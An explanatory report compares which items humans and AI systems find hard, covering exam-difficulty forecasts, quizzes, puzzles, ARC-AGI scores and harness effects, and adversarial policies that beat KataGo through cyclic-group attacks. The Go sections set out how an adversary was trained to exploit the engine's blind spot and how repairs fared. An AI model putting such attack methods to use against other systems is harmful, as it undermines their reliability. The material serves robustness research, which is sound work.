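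A model's forecasts of difficulty barely predict which questions it will get wrong. When one question that a model got wrong is paired with one that it got right, the model had forecast the one it got wrong as harder 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. For GPT-5, the figure was 67%.

Forecasts for the ENEM have similar faults. Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, asked ten models to rate 1,031 questions and compared the ratings with official difficulties. The official figures come from a model with two more parameters per question than the Rasch model:

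P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that a very weak candidate guesses correctly, a is how sharply the question separates weak candidates from strong ones, and b is its difficulty. If c is 0.2, as for blind guessing among five options, a candidate whose ability equals b answers correctly 60% of the time rather than 50%. Two questions with the same b can therefore have different solve rates, so ranking questions by b gives a similar but not identical order to ranking them by failure rate.

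The best models' ratings had a moderate rank correlation with b, but consistently rated questions as easier than candidates found them. The models did much worse on the 38% of questions with pictures, graphs or tables, which Brant and colleagues had turned into text. Telling the models about a candidate's country or background changed the ratings inconsistently. The forecasters in Li and colleagues' study also tended to rate everything as easy.

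Models may hold better information about difficulty than their forecasts suggest. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes a simple linear formula trained to predict human difficulty ratings from the numbers inside a model as it reads a problem. The predictions had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.88 on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions and 0.81 on programming problems from the website Codeforces. The formula had an advantage over Li and colleagues' models because it learned from human ratings of other problems, while they had to guess without any. On a set of school word problems where the ratings came from language models' failures, the correlation was only 0.58, possibly because models' results on maths problems vary a lot from attempt to attempt, which made the ratings noisy.

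### Why models agree with one another

Li and colleagues found that the models' forecasts of question difficulty matched one another better than they matched students' results, especially among the stronger models. They call this a "machine consensus". Agreement between forecasts doesn't by itself show that the models fail the same questions.

Noise in the student data can't explain much of this gap. More than 300 students attempted each medical question, which should make their difficulty ordering quite reliable, yet the forecasts match that ordering worst of all. A more likely explanation is that the models learned from much the same text and received the same instructions. They may all call a question hard because it is long or has technical words, even if most students can answer it. Averaging many such forecasts removes errors specific to one model but not shared ones.

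The evidence that models agree in their actual failures comes from Kordi and colleagues. They re-estimated question difficulty from random subsets of the models, as small as a quarter of the total, and the resulting orderings correlated with the ordering from all the models at 0.998 to 1.000. This shows that the average ordering is very stable for that population, but not that any two models fail the same questions, because averaging over a thousand models hides their differences. Many models on the leaderboard were also modified copies of a few popular ones, so the population is less varied than one might expect from its size.

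This stability could mislead an exam board that wanted to replace its trial students with models, because adding models would make the difficulty estimates more repeatable but no closer to those from students. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) distinguishes two causes of error in the models' estimates. The questions that models find hard differ from those that students find hard, which shifts the estimates. Models also differ too little from one another, which squeezes the estimates into a narrow range and makes them unreliable for easy questions.

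When Li and colleagues told models to behave like weak students, the models' accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 94.6% to 93.9%. Averaging GPT-5's forecasts across four prompts, three telling it to act as a weak, an average or a strong student and one with no such instruction, raised their correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation.

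Other researchers have had more success. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yunting Liu, Shreya Bhandari and Zachary Pardos, who treated models as exam candidates and found that, under certain conditions, the resulting estimates of question difficulty came close to those from people. According to Brant and colleagues, the study found that a varied group of models works better than a single one. Another approach is to choose models whose results already match students' ability levels. This may be useful to an exam board, but it can't show that models in general find the same questions hard as students do, because the researchers selected the models for that match.

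### When people grade the exam

Models also mark exams, so researchers can compare how hard marking is for people and for machines. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combines 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short written answers to the same ten questions. For each result, it measures how well the model's scores agreed with people's scores, using a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

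He measured how hard each question was to grade by how much human graders agreed. This agreement had almost no relation to how well the models did. The estimated effect was 0.00, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.28, and some of the questions that people graded most consistently were among those the models did worst on.

Agreement between graders does not measure how difficult a question is, because graders and pupils have different tasks. Few ten-year-olds will know the capital of Mongolia, but every grader will agree on which answers are right. If a question asks what a story is about, most pupils may write something acceptable while graders disagree over whether it deserves one point or two. Agreement also doesn't measure how often graders make mistakes, since two graders can share the same mistake, or disagree because the marking instructions are vague and neither is clearly wrong.

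Disagreement among human graders limits how closely any model can match them, so models should agree less with graders where graders agree less with each other, even if people and models find grading hard for entirely different reasons. Hardy found no such link, perhaps because the models were so far from human agreement that the limit hardly affected them.

With only ten questions, though, the data can't rule out a modest link in either direction. Hardy warns readers to trust only the direction of his estimates, not their size, and an estimate of zero has no direction. He has better evidence that the models found some kinds of question harder than others. In all seven versions of his analysis, they agreed less with human graders on questions that required understanding a text than on science questions.

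## Quizzes, puzzles and reading tasks

Quizzes, word puzzles and reading tasks depend less on study than exams do and more on what people pick up from ordinary life, so they could reveal mismatches between people and machines that exams miss. But researchers have usually collected fewer human answers for them, and some of the highest correlations come from fewer than twenty data points.

### Quiz questions

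Players of a Japanese app, Minna-de Hayaoshi Quiz, write questions for one another and race to press a buzzer. The app records the share of players who answer each question correctly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on 3,968 of these questions. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 95.0% correctly, while the share of players who answered correctly averaged 41.6% per question.

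This comparison isn't fair, because players can buzz before they have seen the whole question. When GPT-4o saw only the first quarter of each question, its solve rate fell to 44.2%, close to the players'. The buzzer also makes human solve rates a less reliable measure of difficulty, since a player may miss an easy question by guessing too early. The buzzer matters less when comparing kinds of question, unless people guess early more often on some kinds than on others.

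GPT-4o failed 12.7% of the questions whose answer has no Wikipedia entry at all, almost four times the 3.4% it failed when the answer has its own article. The players failed the two kinds about equally often (59.5% and 58.1%). The pattern was similar for questions with a number as the answer. Sarashina2, a model trained mainly on Japanese text, failed 16.3% of these, twice its overall rate of 8.2%, while the players did only slightly worse on them than on other questions. Many of these questions require counting, for example how many US states have a coastline.

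GPT-4o also decided which differently spelled answers counted as correct. It made 7 mistakes in a test of 500 cases (1.4%), which matters when the failure rate is 3.4%. Counting only exact matches widens the gap between answers with and without a Wikipedia entry to 11.3% against 38.5%, but mostly because answers without an entry tend to have several accepted spellings.

Across all the questions, models failed more often where people failed more often, but Sugiura and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. In half of their set-ups, the models' error rate was highest on questions that only 20% to 40% of players missed. One such question asked for a portable light whose name comes from the Ancient Greek for "torch". Two thirds of the players correctly said "lantern", but GPT-4o often said "torch". The average player missed more than half the questions, so there were probably few this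 easy, and the peak could be noise.

### Word puzzles

Tuck and Verma's Spelling Bee study lists ten words that more than 80% of people found but that models missed in more than 92% of attempts. One is "data", which people found 91% of the time and models missed 94% of the time. Others include "papa", "ammo", "illicit" and "loll".

The 92% should be compared with the miss rate for all four-letter words, which was about 72% across all set-ups. That rate was high partly because 30 of the 39 model set-ups were versions of Qwen3, which found few words of any kind. But weak models can't explain the whole result. "Data" appeared in five puzzles, so the 39 set-ups had 195 chances to find it, and they found it 12 times. The nine set-ups of the stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, had 45 of those chances, so they missed the word at least 33 times even if all 12 successes were theirs.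 By the same reasoning, they missed "loll" at least 25 times out of 27.

Tuck and Verma suspect that models give too little probability to unusual letter patterns. They picked the ten words from about 2,000 because the contrast was extreme, so the list doesn't show how common such words are.

Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles are hard, with an average ρ of 0.46. That is higher than the 0.28 to 0.42 between models and people, but the figures aren't comparable, because the first was measured over 58 whole puzzles and the second over 2,710 separate words. Averaging over the roughly 47 words in each puzzle removes much of the noise.

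A very strong model can outscore people on Dutch word puzzles even though the same puzzles are hard for both. For *The Shared Word*, Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 test puzzles in which three clues point to one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to *advocaat*, which is the surname of the coach Dick Advocaat, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each puzzle, and 54.0% of their answers were correct. Each model attempted each puzzle six times, with the clues in a different order each time.

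| Model | No one solved it (43 puzzles) | One of three (47) | Two of three (53) | All three (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.5% of its attempts at the puzzles that all three people failed. This mainly shows that Sol is better at the task, rather than that it finds different puzzles hard. Sol failed 27.5% of the time on these puzzles, almost six times its 4.7% failure rate on those that everyone solved. More than half of its failures were on these 43 puzzles, which make up about a fifth of the set.

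Three answers per puzzle give a rough measure of human difficulty. If 30% of Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three of them will all fail about a third of the time. The spread of results implies that the measure has a reliability of about 0.6, if we treat the three people as interchangeable. Even a machine that ranked the puzzles in their true order of difficulty for people would then reach a ρ of only about 0.77.

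Memory may explain some of Sol's success. Van Noord and Voors based the clues on Dutch Wikipedia pages that list a word's different meanings, and language models usually train on Wikipedia. A simple search program that matched the clues to Wikipedia text picked the right answer from 2,087 candidates 69.0% of the time. Van Noord and Voors inspected the 43 puzzles that no one solved and found no single reason why Sol did so well on them.

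Models and people both did better when the answer was familiar. The answer's frequency in Dutch news text correlated with success at 0.45 for models and 0.34 for people.

### Sentences that mislead readers

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" leads many readers to think that the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that the deer starts a new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested four kinds of garden-path sentence and three other structures that people often misread. One of those three combines several negations, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

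Each person read a single sentence, shown one word at a time, and had five seconds to answer a question about it. Ten people saw each sentence. Their accuracy on the seven structures ranged from 13.3% to 41.7%. Most of the questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score about 50%. Scores below that level suggest that the sentences misled people, although late answers also counted as wrong.

Amouyal and colleagues then ranked the seven structures by accuracy for people and for each of 31 models. The highest correlation between the human ranking and a model's was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. Among models whose size is public, larger ones generally had higher correlations.

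With seven structures, 0.93 means the two rankings differ only by two swaps of neighbouring structures. A random ordering does at least that well 0.3% of the time. But this was the best result among 31 models, and if all 31 had ordered the structures at random and independently, at least one would have reached 0.93 about 10% of the time. The human ranking is also uncertain, because three structures in the middle had accuracies of 28.0%, 29.7% and 32.3%, each based on about 400 answers and with a margin of error of four or five points. The rise with size is better evidence of real agreement than the 0.93.

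The structures that people found slightly harder were much harder for some models. People scored 25.8% on the garden-path sentences and 32.4% on the other three structures, while GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 46.8% and 93.7%. At high effort, GPT-5 scored nearly 90% on the garden-path sentences, so most of its gap at low effort came from how long it reasoned. Amouyal and colleagues report that agreement was higher within the garden-path structures alone, and within the other three alone, than over all seven. With three structures, though, ρ can take only four values (1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1), so a high value for that group is weak evidence of agreement.

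### Text judgements and story analogies

In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave people and nine language models the same tasks: labelling a message's emotion or tone, ranking documents by relevance to a query, and rating how similar two texts are. Some tasks were in several languages, giving 19 combinations of task and language. The rank correlation between people's and models' scores was 0.52, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.57 for individual models.

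The data points are whole tasks, so the figure doesn't show whether people and models misjudge the same messages. Each combination had 20 to 50 items and only one or two human judges, all co-authors of the study. So the judges' personal strengths affect the human ranking, especially in languages with a single judge.

Faulty labels may account for some of the agreement, because they make a task look hard for both people and machines. People scored lowest on emotion labelling, at 45.8%, as did eight of the nine models. The two judges gave the same label to only 52.1% of the messages. El Assadi and colleagues found a message officially labelled joy whose writer felt "very cheated" by a partner who spent hours gaming.

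Story analogies allow people and models to be compared item by item, but there are only 18 items. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) uses a classic set from psychology in which the solver reads a story and chooses which of two others is more analogous. Both candidates share events with the original, but only one shares its chain of causes. People chose correctly 84.7% of the time. Inani and colleagues ran four models 100 times per item, both with a plain instruction and with hints that the model had written for itself.

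Only one of the eight correlations with human accuracy was statistically significant, the 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini with the plain instruction. Inani and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini the smallest of the four models, although OpenAI hasn't published its size. It scored 70%, while Llama 3.1 70B matched people's overall accuracy and had the lowest correlations with them. Even if no model's accuracy were correlated with people's, at least one of eight independent tests would be significant at the usual 5% level about a third of the time.

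The seven other results don't show a lack of agreement either. With 18 items, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant only about one time in five. Inani and colleagues also note that the larger models scored close to perfect when given hints, which left little variation to correlate with anything.

| Study | What it ranks | Number ranked | Agreement with people | Approximate 95% interval |
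|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuck and Verma | words | 2,710 | 0.28 to 0.42, by model | within 0.04 of each figure |
| El Assadi and colleagues | tasks in a given language | 19 | 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.79 |
| Inani and colleagues | stories | 18 | 0.53, best of 8 | 0.08 to 0.80 |
| Amouyal and colleagues | sentence structures | 7 | 0.93, best of 31 | 0.59 to 0.99 |

The intervals come from a standard approximation that uses only the correlation and the number of things ranked. They don't account for picking the best of several models, which would widen the last two. For the text judgements, the data rule out a strong inverse relation and little else. They can't show that people and models agree more about tasks than about words. Only the Spelling Bee, of the four, is large enough to estimate the correlation precisely, and that correlation is modest.

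### The ARC-AGI series

People in these studies failed often enough for the items to be ranked by difficulty, but some benchmark makers choose items that people rarely fail. The best known example is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. ARC Prize is the contest built around it, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim of every version of the benchmark as "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

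Models have largely caught up with people on both versions. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the best models were close to human baselines on the first version, but used roughly 20 to 40 times the human effort. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

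ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. Players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives several later scores, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the latest.

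| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

These scores aren't solve rates. For each level of a game that a model completes, the scorer computes

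level score = (human baseline actions / model's actions)²

and caps the result at 115%, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. The baseline is the number of actions taken by a somewhat better than typical human player. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that a model failed more than a third of the levels, or that it completed all of them with about 26% more actions than the baseline.

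The Decoder's article on the launch describes slightly different rules, with the second-best of ten players as the baseline and a cap of 100%, so the earliest and latest scores may not be strictly comparable. It also mentions a plan to stop a model once it has taken five times as many actions as people needed. A level completed within that limit earns at least 4%, so scores below 1% would mean that models completed very few levels.

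### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. In a long game, it also determines what the model remembers from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

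This difference in memory matters more than how long the model reasons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

GPT-5.6 Sol gained from similar changes in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running the model with its earlier reasoning retained and its old context summarised. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3%, against 7.8% in the official test. That is nearly a fivefold increase, but OpenAI claims only a tripling, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

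Which score to compare with the human baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison. People remember what they tried a minute ago, which makes the Provider Adapter seem closer to how they play. But a set-up designed around one company's models makes it harder to compare models. The Decoder quotes Chollet's view that general-purpose settings open to all customers are fair if testers report the settings and the cost, but that harnesses built for the benchmark are not. A test with Duke University supports his objection to such harnesses. With a harness written by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

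The popular comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, presumably with the Provider Adapter, since that result would be hard to reconcile with a score of 62.7%. EconoTimes (2026), in an article dated 28 October, still gives both figures as Astra's results.

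### Whether a closed gap means that the orderings agree

On ARC-AGI-3, the best like-for-like score rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Clock reading improved more slowly. The best model read about one clock in seven correctly in September 2025, and just over half in Stanford HAI's 2026 report. On the errand questions of Wu and colleagues, the best model still gave the trap answer almost half the time.

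A gap that closes this fast doesn't show that the same things are now hard for machines and people, because scores alone don't determine how things rank in difficulty.

Suppose a test has 100 games that everyone solves and 100 specialist questions that everyone outside the field fails. An early model fails every game and answers every question correctly, so the correlation between human and machine difficulty is −1. A later model solves all 200 items, and the correlation becomes undefined because the model scores the same on every item. To find out what is hard for the later model, testers would have to add harder items until it failed some, and those items might or might not be hard for people.

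Failure rates also can't show which tasks people find harder if people hardly ever fail. If people solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, the number of actions they take could still show which games are harder for them, but the published scores average over games.

The history of the series also counts against the inference. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had nearly closed the gap on the first two versions but scored 30.2% on the third, although all three were meant to be easy for people. The two orderings still differed, because Chollet's team could build new tasks that people solved and the model mostly failed. If the orderings now agree, it should be impossible to build such a set for Astra. Builders could test this by writing new tasks, trying them on people first, and giving Astra every task that most people solve, without discarding the ones Astra gets right.

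A model can also improve on one puzzle format without improving as much on others. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, so the company may have been able to train for the skills that format requires. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

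Studies with human answers for each item are better evidence on whether stronger models rank items by difficulty more as people do, and their results are mixed. In the Spelling Bee, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini had correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with people, compared with 0.28 to 0.30 for most of the weaker Qwen3 models. Larger models also matched people better on the sentence structures but worse on the story analogies, perhaps only because they made so few mistakes on the analogies.

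## Positions that defeat superhuman game engines

Machines overtook people at board games long before they could solve most of the puzzles described above, and Moravec counted checkers among the things that come easily to computers. Games are also a good source of test items, because any position can be turned into one by asking what to play next. A program's record against people shows how well it plays the positions that arise in ordinary games, but it may still fail on other positions that people find easy, as the best Go engines do.

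### How an engine chooses a move

A modern Go engine combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The search follows sequences of moves from the current position, mostly those the network rates highly, and uses the network's estimates of the resulting positions to update the score of each sequence's first move. Visits measure the amount of search per move and are roughly the number of positions the engine examines.

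KataGo, the strongest Go engine anyone can download, learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Training adjusts its network to suggest the moves that its search chose and to predict who wins (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

An engine is superhuman if it beats the best people in ordinary games. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, and KataGo, a later engine, is stronger. Based on games between engines, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo passes the best people at about 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimate that it is more than 600 points above the top-ranked person on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess and Go. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 98% of games against that person.

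### An opponent trained to beat one engine

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against copies of KataGo whose networks stayed fixed, and it learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. The adversary's own network started out random and would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it was winning often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

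A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It left stray stones in an area that KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed without capturing them. Under the strict scoring rules of computer Go, KataGo then got no points for that area. The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way against KataGo playing without search. People playing a friendly game would agree that the stray stones were lost, so these losses are weak evidence about KataGo's skill. The trick stopped working once KataGo used 32 or more search visits, and it failed completely after Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing early.

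They then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and this one found a weakness in how KataGo plays.

### The cyclic group

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

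The adversary starts by placing a few stones that look lost. KataGo surrounds them, and its stones join into a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting it to another of its groups, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then captures the ring, which decides the game.

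In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before the tenth move. In games like this, the estimate usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. In this game, KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189. The team, which included the expert Go player Kellin Pelrine, concluded that even someone who had played for a few months or less might have found a saving move.

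The ring shape itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues took positions that contained a ring and broke the ring by changing one or two stones. They chose changes that had almost no effect on the game, leaving the same groups safe, the same player ahead and the best move unchanged. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the two boards very differently.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
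|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | no | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance, but the fall from nearly 100% is real. At ten million visits, each move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

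More search helps KataGo on individual positions. Pelrine looked at ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and in each he picked the last position from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of the ten. But an adversary trained for longer, against versions that searched more, won with traps that took more moves to play out. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five even with a billion visits.

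With about 150 legal moves at each turn, there are more than 10¹⁷ possible sequences of eight moves. The search can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and it uses the network to choose which ones, so an error in how the network evaluates rings also misdirects the search.

### Novices, ratings and an expert playing by hand

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server.

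No set of ratings can fit this loop. The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the gap D between the two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Elo model is the Rasch model with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty and a different unit. A win rate of 97.3% would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, but its games against people put it far below any professional. The estimate of KataGo's superhuman rating also assumes that results carry over from one opponent to another. ELF OpenGo's 20 wins against professionals make it fairly safe to conclude that KataGo is superhuman, but the figure of 600 points is less certain.

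The novices' wins don't show that they can handle the ring. A novice may never build one, or may win because the adversary plays badly everywhere else. Nobody has measured how many amateurs find the saving move in ring positions, so the evidence that these positions are easy for people is mostly expert judgment, a proxy for difficulty. That judgment is at least plausible, since Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily tell novices how to defend.

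Pelrine learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time. With only 15 games, his true win rate could be anywhere from about 68% to nearly 100%, but even the best professionals would expect to win almost none. He also won when he let the bot start with three, five and nine extra stones. A professional given nine extra stones would almost never lose to a person or a machine. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another engine, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

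Other people have since used the attack against several more engines, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt. The adversary did much worse against engines it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine's version may have worked better against other engines because he understood the general idea and could adapt it to each opponent.

### Attempts at repair

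In December 2022 KataGo's creator, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training, so that about 0.08% of its practice games started from one. The adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the newer networks, even though the network used only 32 visits. But after more training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which this time used 4,096 visits.

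Tseng and colleagues tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and also tried two others. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the current adversary, playing 18% of its practice games against it, and then the adversary learned to beat the improved KataGo. The other was to change the type of network. The engines beaten so far probably all used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained an engine built on a transformer, a network in which every part of the board can exchange information directly with every other part.

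| Defence | New adversary's win rate | KataGo's or the engine's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same network and adversary | 27% | 65,536 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair, last adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same, against a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
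| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language account of the same work, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues' paper. All of these adversaries won by capturing a ring, though the rings differed in size, shape and the stones inside them. To people, these differences were slight and made the rings no harder to defend. But training KataGo on one kind of ring did not reliably protect it against the others.

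The repairs still made attacks require more computing. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. In the training contest, the attacking side needed 18 times as much computing as the defending side. Training KataGo against any one fixed attack took little computing, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might eventually make an engine safe.

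The transformer engine won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Its losses to ring attacks show that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play. An engine that always plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to build a ring.

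Another attack on KataGo, called the gift attack, does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it was less effective when KataGo searched more.

### KataGo since 2025

KataGo began using transformer networks for its own practice games in August 2026. According to its update log, these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The log includes no test of them against ring attacks. The 2024 result suggests that switching to transformers won't remove the weakness by itself, but Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer for only 563 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for one day), compared with at least 15,881 for the KataGo network that the original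 adversary beat.

Networks that mix convolutional and transformer layers have shown some improvement. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes one, ResTNet, that alternates the two, and reports that this lowered the success rate of an adversary's attacks from 70.44% to 23.91% while also making the engine stronger in ordinary games. Go Magic's edited interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* includes circular groups among the things that Go engines still struggle with.

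KataGo's published ratings can't show whether the weakness is gone, because they come only from games between KataGo networks. A network could gain hundreds of rating points in these games without having to defend a ring of stones.

### Chess fortresses and Penrose's position

In chess, the clearest cases are fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw despite having less material. Suppose White has a king, a bishop that moves on light squares and a pawn on the right-hand edge of the board, and Black has only a king, in the corner where the pawn would promote. An extra bishop and pawn are usually enough to win, but this corner is a dark square, so the bishop can never drive the king out and the game is a draw. Chess engines can look this one up in complete tables of positions with up to seven pieces.

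The physicist Roger Penrose publicised a much larger fortress in 2017, with 17 pieces. White has a king on e2 and pawns on a2, b3, c4 and c6. Black has a king on a6, a queen on a5, rooks on a4 and b5, bishops on e5, f4 and g3, and pawns on a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5. Black leads 33 to 4 by the usual count, which gives nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop and one for a pawn.

The position is nevertheless a draw, and the proof is short:

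1. Black's queen, rooks and king have no legal moves, because Black's own pieces block them and White's pawn on c6 guards the only free square next to the king. Black's pawns can't move either.
2. So Black can move only the bishops, and all three are on dark squares.
3. White's king and pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can never attack them.
4. White can therefore move the king from one light square to another for as long as the game lasts.

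White can go wrong only by moving a pawn, for example to capture one of the rooks, which would let Black's other pieces out.

Penrose argued that a computer would assume Black was winning, while a person would soon see that this was wrong. An engine's score for the position depends on its version and on how long it searches. Stockfish, the leading free chess engine, moves its score closer to zero as moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so its evaluation should approach a draw as the bishops shuffle.

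A wrong score doesn't always lead to a wrong move, though. An engine playing White would probably hold the draw. Its search would find that freeing Black's queen loses quickly, so it would move only its king. Whether the engine solves this item therefore depends on whether it has to judge the position or play it. The position is also very artificial, since Black could have three dark-squared bishops only by promoting two pawns to bishops. Ring attacks are much stronger evidence of a weakness, because KataGo loses games to them.

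### From average strength to strength on every position

These cases support an argument against inferring that a superhuman engine can handle any position that people can:

1. An engine counts as superhuman because of its results in whole games against strong opponents who play normally.
2. An engine that learns from self-play trains mostly on positions that arise when it plays itself.
3. Games like these hardly ever reach some positions, including some that an amateur could handle.
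4. On such positions, the network has to extrapolate from different ones and can be badly wrong. Search corrects the error only if the consequences show up in the sequences it examines.
5. An engine can therefore have superhuman results and still fail on positions that people find easy.
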